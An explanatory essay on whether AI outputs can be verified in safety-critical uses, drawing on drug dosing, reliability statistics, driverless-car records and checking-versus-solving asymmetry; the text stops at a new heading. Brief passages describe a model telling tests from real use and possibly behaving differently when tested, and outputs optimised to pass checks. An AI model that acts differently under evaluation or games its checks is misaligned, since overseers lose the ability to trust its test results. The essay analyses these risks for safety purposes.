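# Verifiability of AI outputs as a condition for trusting AI in safety-critical uses

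## What does it mean for an AI output to be verifiable?

An AI system's output, such as software, a mathematical proof, a diagnosis or a plan, is verifiable when someone who does not trust the system can establish whether the output is correct with an acceptable amount of effort. Most of the vocabulary comes from engineering, mathematics and medicine, where people checked each other's work long before AI. The subject matters more now because people give AI systems tasks where a mistake does serious harm, and then have to decide whether to act on an answer they did not work out themselves.

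Drug dosing shows on a small scale what a check involves. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine dosing questions to 101 children's nurses and three large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In one question, a doctor has ordered the painkiller dipyrone at 10 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 10 kg. The bottle contains 1.25 g in every 5 ml, and the task is to work out how many millilitres the child should get.

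Suppose an AI gives a child's drug dose as 0.4 ml. A nurse can check this using the child's weight, the order and the label, without judging whether the AI is reliable. The child weighs 10 kg and the order is for 10 mg per kilogram, so the dose is 100 mg. The label lists 250 mg per millilitre, so 100 mg takes up 0.4 ml.

### The parts of a check

The AI here is the generator, the system or person that produces the output. The nurse is the checker, the person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects it. A checker judges the output against a specification, a statement of the requirements a correct output must meet. Here the specification is the doctor's order that the syringe contain 10 mg of dipyrone per kilogram of the child's body weight.

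If the AI writes out the two lines of arithmetic next to its answer, it supplies a certificate (or witness), extra evidence that makes it easy to check that this one output is correct. The nurse gains little from it because the arithmetic is short. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A program that returns 3 for the numbers 21 and 15 can add 3 and −4 as a certificate, because 3 × 21 − 4 × 15 = 3. Any number that divides both 21 and 15 must also divide that difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 3. The user then only has to confirm that 3 divides both numbers, and doesn't need to know how the program found it.

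A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because a nurse who finds an error in the AI's working still doesn't know whether the dose is wrong.

A good check is both sound and complete. It is sound if it does not accept wrong outputs, or accepts them only with a stated small probability. It is complete if it accepts correct outputs that come with proper support. Soundness alone is not enough, because a nurse who refused every dose would never accept a wrong one but would also block every correct one. In the strict theoretical sense, soundness covers every possible wrong output, including those designed to fool the checker. Hospitals can measure something weaker, the miss rate, which is the share of wrong outputs occurring in practice that a checker accepts.

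The risk to the patient is the chance that a dose the nurse has accepted is wrong. Unless the nurse's miss rate is close to zero, this chance also depends on the AI's reliability. Suppose the AI gets a share *p* of doses wrong, the nurse's miss rate is *m*, and the nurse accepts every correct dose. The share of accepted doses that are wrong is then *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*). With *p* at 10% and *m* at 30%, this is about 3.2%, or one accepted dose in 31. With *p* at 1% and the same nurse, it is about 0.3%.

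In an interactive proof, a concept from computer science, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. The theory traditionally assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption for human checkers, and studies of nursing practice give good reason to do so. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that nurses carried out the required double check in about half to nearly all administrations, depending on the setting. In one observational study, only about 1% of the double checks were fully independent.

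The trusted base is everything the checker takes for granted, all of which must be right for a successful check to show that the output is correct. For the dipyrone dose, it includes the scale, the label, the order and the nurse's arithmetic. It excludes the AI, because the purpose of the check is to avoid having to trust the AI. Programmers try to keep the trusted base small. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes a software library whose developers wrote checker programs that they argued were simple enough to be evidently correct. An error could then go unnoticed only if the main program produced a wrong output with an invalid certificate and the checker accepted it. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* proves mathematically that the checkers are correct.

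### A matter of degree

The dipyrone question has one right answer, which most adults could find on the label. Many dosing questions are harder. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six AI systems, mostly the free versions available in summer 2025, for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with failing kidneys. The answers agreed with the investigators' reading of the literature 63% of the time on average, from 28% for the worst system to 94% for the best. When the same user repeated a question to the same system, the daily dose could be up to eleven times as high. Newer models may well do better, but their answers to such questions will be no easier to check.

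One of those answers contained an error that anybody could catch and another that only a specialist could. The system, Claude, recommended 320–400 mg of the antibiotic meropenem per day for a two-year-old who weighed 10 kg and was on a machine that did the work of her kidneys. It stated that this dose was 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour, and anyone with a calculator can check that this hourly figure is ten times too high. Catching the error in the daily total requires knowing the literature, which supports 800–1,200 mg for a child of this weight, at least twice what Claude recommended.

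A nurse on a night shift may not be able to verify an output that a clinical pharmacologist could. Hambrick and colleagues point out that AI advice is most attractive where specialists are scarce, which is also where staff are least able to spot its subtler mistakes.

The result of a check also depends on the tools and reference works used. When the investigators rescored the same answers against LexiComp, a drug reference that hospitals commonly use, Claude's agreement fell from 69% to 28%. Experts in this field often accept a range of doses where a novice expects a single number, so part of the difficulty is that what counts as a correct dose is unsettled.

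Time is another constraint on checking. Almost every answer in the study recommended measuring the drug in the patient's blood, which is a good check but can only be done after treatment has begun. Even quick checks take many hours in total. Westbrook and colleagues (2021; abstract on the infusion-therapy site IVTeam) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital and found that a double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. According to Zhao and colleagues, nurses under time pressure sometimes skip the second check when the risk seems low or they feel sure of a colleague.

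*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verifying an answer as determining whether it is correct, and places tasks on a spectrum according to how far the evidence supports verification. Its example near the easy end is a maze. If an AI claims that a way out exists and draws the path, a person can trace it in seconds, and Fok and Weld argue that even 90% of the path would save enough effort to be useful. This check can confirm the AI's claim but not refute it, because a drawn path that runs through a wall does not show that the maze has no exit. Checking a drug dose against the known safe maximum is also one-sided, since a dose above the maximum is wrong but a dose below it may be right or wrong.

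### Four things that are not output checking

Researchers and companies also use "verification" and related words for several other activities. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), for example, distinguishes work on whether a model computes the desired function from work on its robustness to hostile inputs or its provenance. The activities below are worth doing, but none of them establishes whether the dose in front of the nurse is right.

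- Proving properties of a whole system means establishing that the system has certain features, whether the verifier controls it or, as Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, stresses, somebody else does. Engineers might prove that a dosing program never recommends more than a fixed maximum, and a dose under that maximum could still be wrong for this child.
- Testing average accuracy means measuring how often a system is right on a set of questions. In the study by Levin and colleagues two of the models answered all nine questions correctly and the nurses averaged 93%, which is encouraging but leaves open whether the next answer is right.
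- Explaining how a model reached its answer means describing the steps or factors behind it. In the meropenem case the system used suitable equations to work out how fast the drug would leave the body, and then gave a dose without showing how it followed from them. An explanation can serve as a certificate only if the checker can follow it all the way to the answer.
- Proving cryptographically which model produced the answer means showing that the output came from the named model and no other. A hospital could hold such a proof for every dose from its approved model, and the wrong doses would carry proofs as valid as the right ones.

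Cryptographic proof of origin causes the most confusion because it uses the same vocabulary. Project VAIL's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* defines "verifiability" as the ability to prove that a model process is authentic, and treats accuracy as a separate requirement. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), one form of soundness means that an adversary has only a small probability of getting the test to accept a different model's output as the named model's. A proof can be sound in this sense even if the output is false.

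### Verification and validation

A check can also succeed completely and still fail to prevent a disaster because the specification was wrong. Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which takes its definitions from the international quality standard ISO 9000, verification requires evidence that a thing meets its specified requirements, while validation requires evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", wording that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats.

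A doctor at a San Francisco hospital meant to order a single 160 mg pill of an antibiotic for a teenage patient. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), an input error turned this into 38.5 pills. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that the nurse thought 39 pills seemed a lot. She scanned the barcode on the first one, and the screen showed 39 as the intended dose, so she gave him all of them. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

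The scan correctly confirmed that the pills matched the order, but it could not show that the order was wrong for the boy. Worse, the successful scan seems to have eased a doubt that was correct. Robert Wachter, a physician who interviewed the nurse, blames a habit of deferring to technology because it is so often right.

The opposite failure also occurs. In a case on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, a doctor ordered 800 mg of the anti-seizure drug phenytoin. The nurse misread the order as 8,000 mg and gave that amount, which would have taken 32 vials when four were enough. The patient died within minutes. The specification, which was the doctor's order, was right, and correctly comparing the dose with it would have saved her.

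### The claim under examination

A use of AI is safety-critical when a wrong output can cause death, serious injury or comparable damage. The term applies to the use rather than the model, since the same model may draft a newsletter and propose a drug dose.

The claim that verifiability is a condition for trusting AI in safety-critical uses can take a strong or a weak form. The strong form is that nobody should rely on an AI output in such a use unless someone has checked that particular output. Hambrick and colleagues take this position for their own field, arguing that a user with relevant expertise must review what the AI produces before it reaches a patient. The weak form is that checking provides the best reason to rely on an output when a check is available, which allows for other reasons when it isn't.

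The strong form is false if relying on an AI output without a check is ever justified, and Fok and Weld offer a possible example. They imagine a task on which a person has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. They argue that if the person is unsure of the answer, it is appropriate to accept the AI's, even if it later proves wrong. They call this strategy-graded reliance because they judge the decision by what the person could expect beforehand.

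The same numbers also raise some doubt about the weak form. If the only available check is the judgement of that person who is right 60% of the time, using it to overrule the AI would mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. The weak form is therefore plausible only for checks that are reasonably sound and complete, which an available second opinion may not be. However, Fok and Weld's example assumes that the AI is right 99.999% of the time, and in a hospital somebody would have to establish that figure.

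## Can a good track record take the place of checking each output?

Fok and Weld's imagined AI is right 99.999% of the time, or wrong once in 100,000 answers. The obvious way to establish such a figure is to give the system questions with known answers and count its errors. If it makes none, the error rate a tester can claim depends on the number of questions.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the system fails on any one trial, and suppose the trials are independent, so that one failure does not make another more or less likely. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen none can rule out every value of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*,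 so this largest value is about 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that a system meets Fok and Weld's figure of no more than 1 failure in 100,000 would therefore take 300,000 correct answers in a row. A single error would raise the number of answers needed to about 470,000.

Engineers who build flight controls often want far lower failure rates. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of testing one unit. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They used a less demanding standard,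 the expected wait until the first failure, and still got about 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. They note that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In their data, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued to the target rate, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

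Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, testers can't establish whether failures are independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, versions fail together once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would most likely not reveal it. Anyone who asks three AI models the same question and trusts the majority answer makes a similar assumption about independence.

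Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept lower reliability requirements or give up on showing by experiment that a system meets the original ones. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

Systems that make decisions less often can be tested in less time. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing. A system that handles one input a day needs about 1.3 years to meet the same target, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to determine whether each test answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. An AI that suggests drug doses seems to belong with the slower systems, and a laboratory could run thousands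 of cases overnight, but someone would still have to check each dose. A track record consists of checked outputs, so it can spare a hospital future checks only if someone was able to do the earlier ones.

### Changed conditions and rare inputs

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same and that future inputs resemble past ones. An update breaks the first assumption because, strictly speaking, a new version has no record. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, pools the crash data from all its software releases because splitting the data by release would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. Pooling is a sensible way to find out whether its cars have made the roads safer so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

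The second assumption fails when the task changes, even if the new task looks similar. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks. But on one complex problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. The paper also cites evidence that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use nearly as well as people could. A model that can detect a test might behave differently during it, and a good test record would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

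Even when conditions stay the same, a good track record can hide a high failure rate on rare inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, and a system has handled 100,000 inputs without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.003%. But only about ten of those inputs were unusual, and at the same confidence level, ten successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 26% on such inputs.

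School buses have been this sort of input for Waymo. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix in November 2025. The US road safety regulator says most of the violations came after that, and in November 2026 it began examining whether the fix had worked. Stopped school buses account for so few of the miles driven that a serious fault in handling them could barely affect the overall crash rate. The fault could also affect every car with the same software, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects one car.

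### What a check adds

The earlier calculation for the nurse assumed that she accepts every correct dose. Real checkers also reject some correct outputs. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, and the checker misses a share *m* of those and rejects a share *r* of the correct ones, then the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through, and the second term of the denominator is the share that are correct and get through.

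If a generator is wrong 2% of the time, and a checker misses 1% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct outputs, about 0.02% of the accepted outputs are wrong, or one in 4,700. If the checker misses half the errors instead, about 1.1% are wrong, which is not much better than the 2% with no check. The false rejections hardly affect safety, but they create extra work. The better checker rejects about 7% of outputs, and roughly seven in ten of those were correct.

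A check also reduces the amount of testing needed. To show an error rate of 0.02% from a track record alone, a tester would need about 14,000 outputs in a row without an error. With the check, 150 outputs without an error are enough to bound *p* at 2%, and 300 wrong outputs, all caught, are enough to bound *m* at 1%. (Each bound holds at 95% confidence, so the combined claim is a little weaker.)

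The weakness is that the 300 wrong outputs have to resemble the errors the generator will make in use. A nurse who catches 300 planted arithmetic errors may still miss a dosing error that only a specialist would notice. A miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes also doesn't show how often a checker will miss errors in outputs that training has optimised to pass the check.

A poor check can also turn a right decision into a wrong one. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped in January 2026 for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus, but the children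 would have been safer if the car had stayed where it was.

### The case for relying on the record

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have long used treatments whose workings nobody understood, and were right to do so because they had evidence that the treatments helped patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still give lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain. London adds that medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so a doctor who insists on an explanation may prefer a plausible story to a treatment that works. He concludes that AI developers should likewise show by careful testing that a system is accurate at a specific task, and that regulators should limit its use to that task.

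London mainly argues against requiring explanations, which is different from requiring checks. But his examples also count against the strong form of the claim, because a doctor who prescribes aspirin cannot verify beforehand that it will help the patient.

The analogy has limits. If a trial with 3,000 patients finds no case of some side effect, the rule of three implies that the side effect could still affect one patient in 1,000. Medicine accepts this uncertainty, partly because doctors keep watching for harm after a drug is in use, but such a trial comes nowhere near establishing a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. An aspirin tablet is also the same for every patient, while an AI system produces a new output each time and its developer may replace the model next month. London's restriction to tested tasks deals with part of this problem, but the system may still fail on rare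 inputs within a task.

Durán and Formanek make a more general argument in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper on computer simulations. A simulation may involve too many steps for anyone to follow, so scientists cannot justify its result by retracing the computation. Durán and Formanek instead use reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Under their version, computational reliabilism, a scientist may trust a simulation's result if there are good grounds for thinking the simulation reliable. They list four such grounds, all of which a scientist can have without checking the result in question: verification and validation, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

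An old objection to reliabilism is that it's unclear which process has to be reliable. An AI that recommends a dose for a child with failing kidneys is answering a medical question, a dosing question and a question about children with failing kidneys, and its error rate may differ for each. The narrower the description, the fewer past cases to count. A reliabilist can reply that checkers have the same problem, since a nurse's miss rate also comes from past cases of some kind. This reply is good when the check relies on expert judgement, but much weaker when the check is a short calculation, because anyone who follows the calculation can see why a wrong answer would fail it.

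Konrad and colleagues compare AI with human experts. Nobody demands a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting her operate. Hospitals and the public rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to take her licence away. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for the view that explained internals should decide whether an AI system goes into use. In its place they propose six conditions for each specific use:

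- the use has a defined domain
- someone independent can check the system's outputs
- someone monitors its performance after release
- a named party is accountable for it
- the people it affects can contest its decisions
- there is a procedure for withdrawing it.

If any one is missing, the use does not go ahead, however well it does on the others.

Konrad and colleagues count crash statistics and clinical trials as forms of verification, alongside machine-checked proofs and review by institutions, so a well-kept track record can meet their requirement. Where no form of verification exists, they would let an AI advise an accountable person but not act alone. But their conditions are yes-or-no questions and do not settle how long the record must be, which was the problem for Butler and Finelli. In practice, the record is often missing. One review they cite found a prospective study of performance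 after release for only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the largest test so far of relying on a track record, since nobody approves each turn and lane change. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show they were safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's project, now Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not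 prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the 2016 figure. They drove most of those miles in passenger service, so most of the evidence arrived after the decision to put the cars into service.

The figure of 275 million miles also assumes that nobody dies. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that nobody blamed the Waymo. Reyes Law, a law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026 and finds no proof that a Waymo caused a death. But the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these crashes too. One death raises the required distance to about 435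 million miles, and three raise it to about 710 million. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, and the evidence on them is strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58) and 82% fewer with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found a rate 68% below that of human drivers for crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% below for injury crashes (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Results varied by city, from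 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Neither comparison is perfect. The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and the human averages include drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo's figures cover surface streets in cities with little snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. Still, these problems can't easily explain a reduction of 80% or more in injuries. The record gives a passenger on those streets a good reason to choose the driverless car over a ride with an average human driver. So the strong claim that nobody should rely on an unchecked output where lives are at stake looks false.

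Driving is unusually well suited to this kind of evidence. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, human driving results in about one death per 3.7 million hours, just inside Butler and Finelli's range for moderate reliability. A target of one failure in a billion hours is about 270 times stricter. Crashes are also hard to overlook, since people notice an inflated airbag. By contrast, a child given half the right dose of an antibiotic may recover more slowly without anyone recording an error.

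Even so, Waymo decides whether to release new software by testing each version against set criteria, not by looking at its crash record. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process worked. IIHS points out that other operators must report their crashes but don't have to publish how far their cars have driven, so the public can't calculate how often they crash.

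## Which tasks are easier to check than to do?

Building a track record and checking a single output both require someone to tell right answers from wrong ones. For some tasks this takes almost no effort compared with finding the answer, and for others it takes more. Computer scientists have a precise theory of the easy cases, which Sudoku illustrates.

A Sudoku is easier to check than to solve. The solver starts with a 9-by-9 grid that already contains some digits, and fills in the rest so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. To check a completed grid, a person looks through these 27 groups and confirms that the original digits are still in place. If 51 cells are blank, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them, and only one is right. Solvers can rule out most of these without trying them, and a computer can solve a newspaper puzzle in less than a second,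 but the gap between solving and checking widens as the grid grows. Checking a grid with *N* rows and *N* columns requires reading each of the *N*² cells three times. For every known solving method, the worst-case time grows faster than any fixed power of *N*.

Each puzzle has a corresponding yes-or-no question, which is whether the grid has a solution. This kind of question belongs to the class NP if some quick checking program accepts at least one reasonably short certificate whenever the answer is yes, and accepts none whenever the answer is no. For Sudoku, the certificate is the completed grid. The requirement for yes answers is completeness and the requirement for no answers is soundness, both in the strict sense. "Quick" means that the program runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

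The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer from scratch in polynomial time. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker that can work out the answer itself doesn't need a certificate. The P = NP problem is whether a computer can solve in polynomial time whatever it can verify in polynomial time (Cook 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, footnote). Most computer scientists believe it can't. If they are right, some questions are much harder to answer than to check, however clever the person or machine answering them.

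NP is only a rough guide to everyday checking. It describes how effort grows with the size of a problem, not how many minutes a nurse needs, and it applies only to precisely stated questions.

### "There is" and "there is no"

The definition of NP guarantees a certificate only when the answer is yes. Suppose the task is to colour each of the 100 points in a graph red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If this is possible, a valid colouring proves it, and a checker can confirm the colouring by going through the lines one by one. There is no comparably simple proof that it is impossible, because such a proof must rule out all of the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to colour the points.

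Some claims of impossibility have a short certificate. To show that a graph can't be coloured with two colours, it is enough to point to a loop with an odd number of points. The colours have to alternate around the loop, so the first and last points, which are joined, would have the same colour. Every graph that can't be coloured with two colours contains such a loop. For three colours, nobody knows a certificate that is always short, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A claim that Fok and Weld's maze has no way out would also be easy to check. An AI could shade every square that a walker can reach from the start, and a person could confirm that walls enclose the shaded area.

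The same difference matters in software. One input that makes a program misbehave proves that it has a flaw. To show by testing that it has none, someone would have to try every input, and a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. At a billion tests a second, this would take about 10²² years. Luu's *Testing v. informal reasoning* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

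Saghir (2026), in *The verification asymmetry*, argues that AI agents succeed in computer security where their results are easy to check. An attacker needs only one flaw and can confirm it with one example, while a defender wants to know that no flaws remain. A mathematical proof can rule out flaws for every input at once, and a program can check the proof, so Saghir goes too far in saying that nobody can check the defender's claim. But somebody has to produce the proof and define exactly what counts as a flaw.

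Most safety claims are hard to check because they are about what a system never does. A hospital wants to know that a dosing program never recommends a dangerous dose, and a city wants to know that a driverless car never passes a stopped school bus. No period of safe operation, however long, can prove either claim, although a single violation would disprove it.

### What makes a check cheap or expensive

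A checker needs a specification, and for many tasks nobody has written one. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of choosing a fridge. The buyer wants the fridge that best serves their own long-term values, but can't write a test that only that fridge would pass. Even if an AI supplied a mathematical proof that one fridge was best, the buyer couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. The comment also gives the example of a program written by a contractor. Software tools can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but writing that specification often takes as much work as writing the program.

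Even with a clear specification, a check may come too late to prevent harm. For example, a blood test may show that an antibiotic dose was wrong only after it has harmed the patient. When a check takes seconds, the checker can also reject an output and ask for another a thousand times a day.

Many outputs can be checked by trying them out, which is convenient if a failure does no harm. Jan Leike, who then led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, points out in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that nobody can safely run code that might be malicious before reviewing it carefully. He suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Running the code on an isolated computer helps, but only if the isolation holds and the code behaves the same way there as elsewhere.

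Checking also gets harder as the number of things that must all be right grows. The comment about the fridge describes a company in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. If any part is faulty, the product fails. Even if each part has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the product works only 37% of the time. When it fails, a worker may not be able to tell whether their part caused the failure. Long proofs and treatment plans with many steps have the same structure.

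These factors can pull in different directions for the same task, as the table shows.

| Task | Specification | Compact certificate | Speed of feedback | Safe to try out? | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solution | Exact | The completed grid | Minutes | Yes | 27 groups of digits |
| Dipyrone dose from a doctor's order | Exact, if the order is right | Two lines of arithmetic | Seconds | No | One short calculation |
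| Antibiotic dose for a child with failing kidneys | Unsettled among experts | None | Hours or days | No | Several clinical judgements |
| Program from an untrusted source | Usually incomplete | A proof, if somebody writes one | Seconds for each test | Only in isolation | Correct behaviour on every input |
| Choice of fridge | Mostly in the buyer's head | None | Years | Yes | Everything the buyer will come to care about |

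Trying out the dipyrone dose is dangerous, but checking it is easy because the arithmetic makes a trial unnecessary. A good certificate, such as this arithmetic, can make up for a lack of safe feedback, which is why it matters whether AI systems can learn to supply certificates. Trials of the fridge are safe but don't help much because they take years.

### Verifier's law

How easy a task is to check affects how good AI becomes at it, as well as how far people can trust the result. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), gives several examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. Sudoku and crosswords take a long time to solve and little time to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Answering a question from BrowseComp, a set of test questions for AI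 systems, may require searching hundreds of web pages, but a proposed answer is often easy to check.

Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. Wei gives the examples of adding two 900-digit numbers and writing some data-processing programs, where following another person's code takes as long as writing one's own. Checking is sometimes harder than doing the task. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

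Checking that a website's features work is easier than checking that it never does something it shouldn't. A layperson can see that photographs load and messages arrive on Instagram, but not whether the site leaks passwords. Instagram is therefore a less clear example of a task that is easier to check than to do.

Wei's verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a method in which a system makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Anyone who can check solutions automatically can produce those scores. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

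- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, have been easy to verify, and AI has so far solved them. But he notes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The pattern would look much the same if AI were improving at everything. The explanation from reinforcement learning supports the law better than the benchmarks do. "Proportional" is best taken loosely, since Wei gives no unit for measuring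 either side.

His main example of the law is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can quickly confirm that an arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, which is enough to show that AlphaEvolve has beaten the previous record. It is harder to confirm that no smaller hexagon would work.

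Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem. Enough test cases let people check whether a program works without reading through it, which is how the programming site Leetcode marks solutions. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch soccer players makes it easier to check an answer to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on the list.

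Preparing a check in advance is worthwhile when people use it often. If a set of tests takes ten hours to write and an AI submits 1,000 candidate programs, the preparation averages 36 seconds per program. For a problem that comes up once, preparation may take as much time as it saves, and nobody can write an answer key for an unsolved problem. Tests also cover only the inputs their author thought of, so a program that passes them could still fail on others.

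In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, compares AI's effect on jobs with that of computers in the 1980s. Those computers automated tasks that people could specify step by step, such as typing and bookkeeping. He argues that AI automates tasks that people can verify, because a system can practise them. To practise, the system must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. For other tasks, developers have to hope that skills carry over from the practised ones, or fall back on weaker methods such as imitation. Karpathy thinks this explains why AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics and code but more slowly in strategic and creative work.

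Karpathy's list of verifiable things includes the time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure this exactly and train a system to increase it, but a high number doesn't make a video true or good for anyone. Karpathy calls a task verifiable if a machine can score the output, but trusting the output requires that the score reflect whether it is correct. Wei's low-noise condition comes closer to this requirement. When a system is trained to raise its score, the score can become a very poor measure of correctness.

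Karpathy's conditions also imply that a lot of safety-critical work is hard for an AI to practise directly. A doctor can't give a child a wrong dose and then start again. A simulated patient can be reset, but what the AI learns is then only as accurate as the simulation.

### Two refutations from 2026

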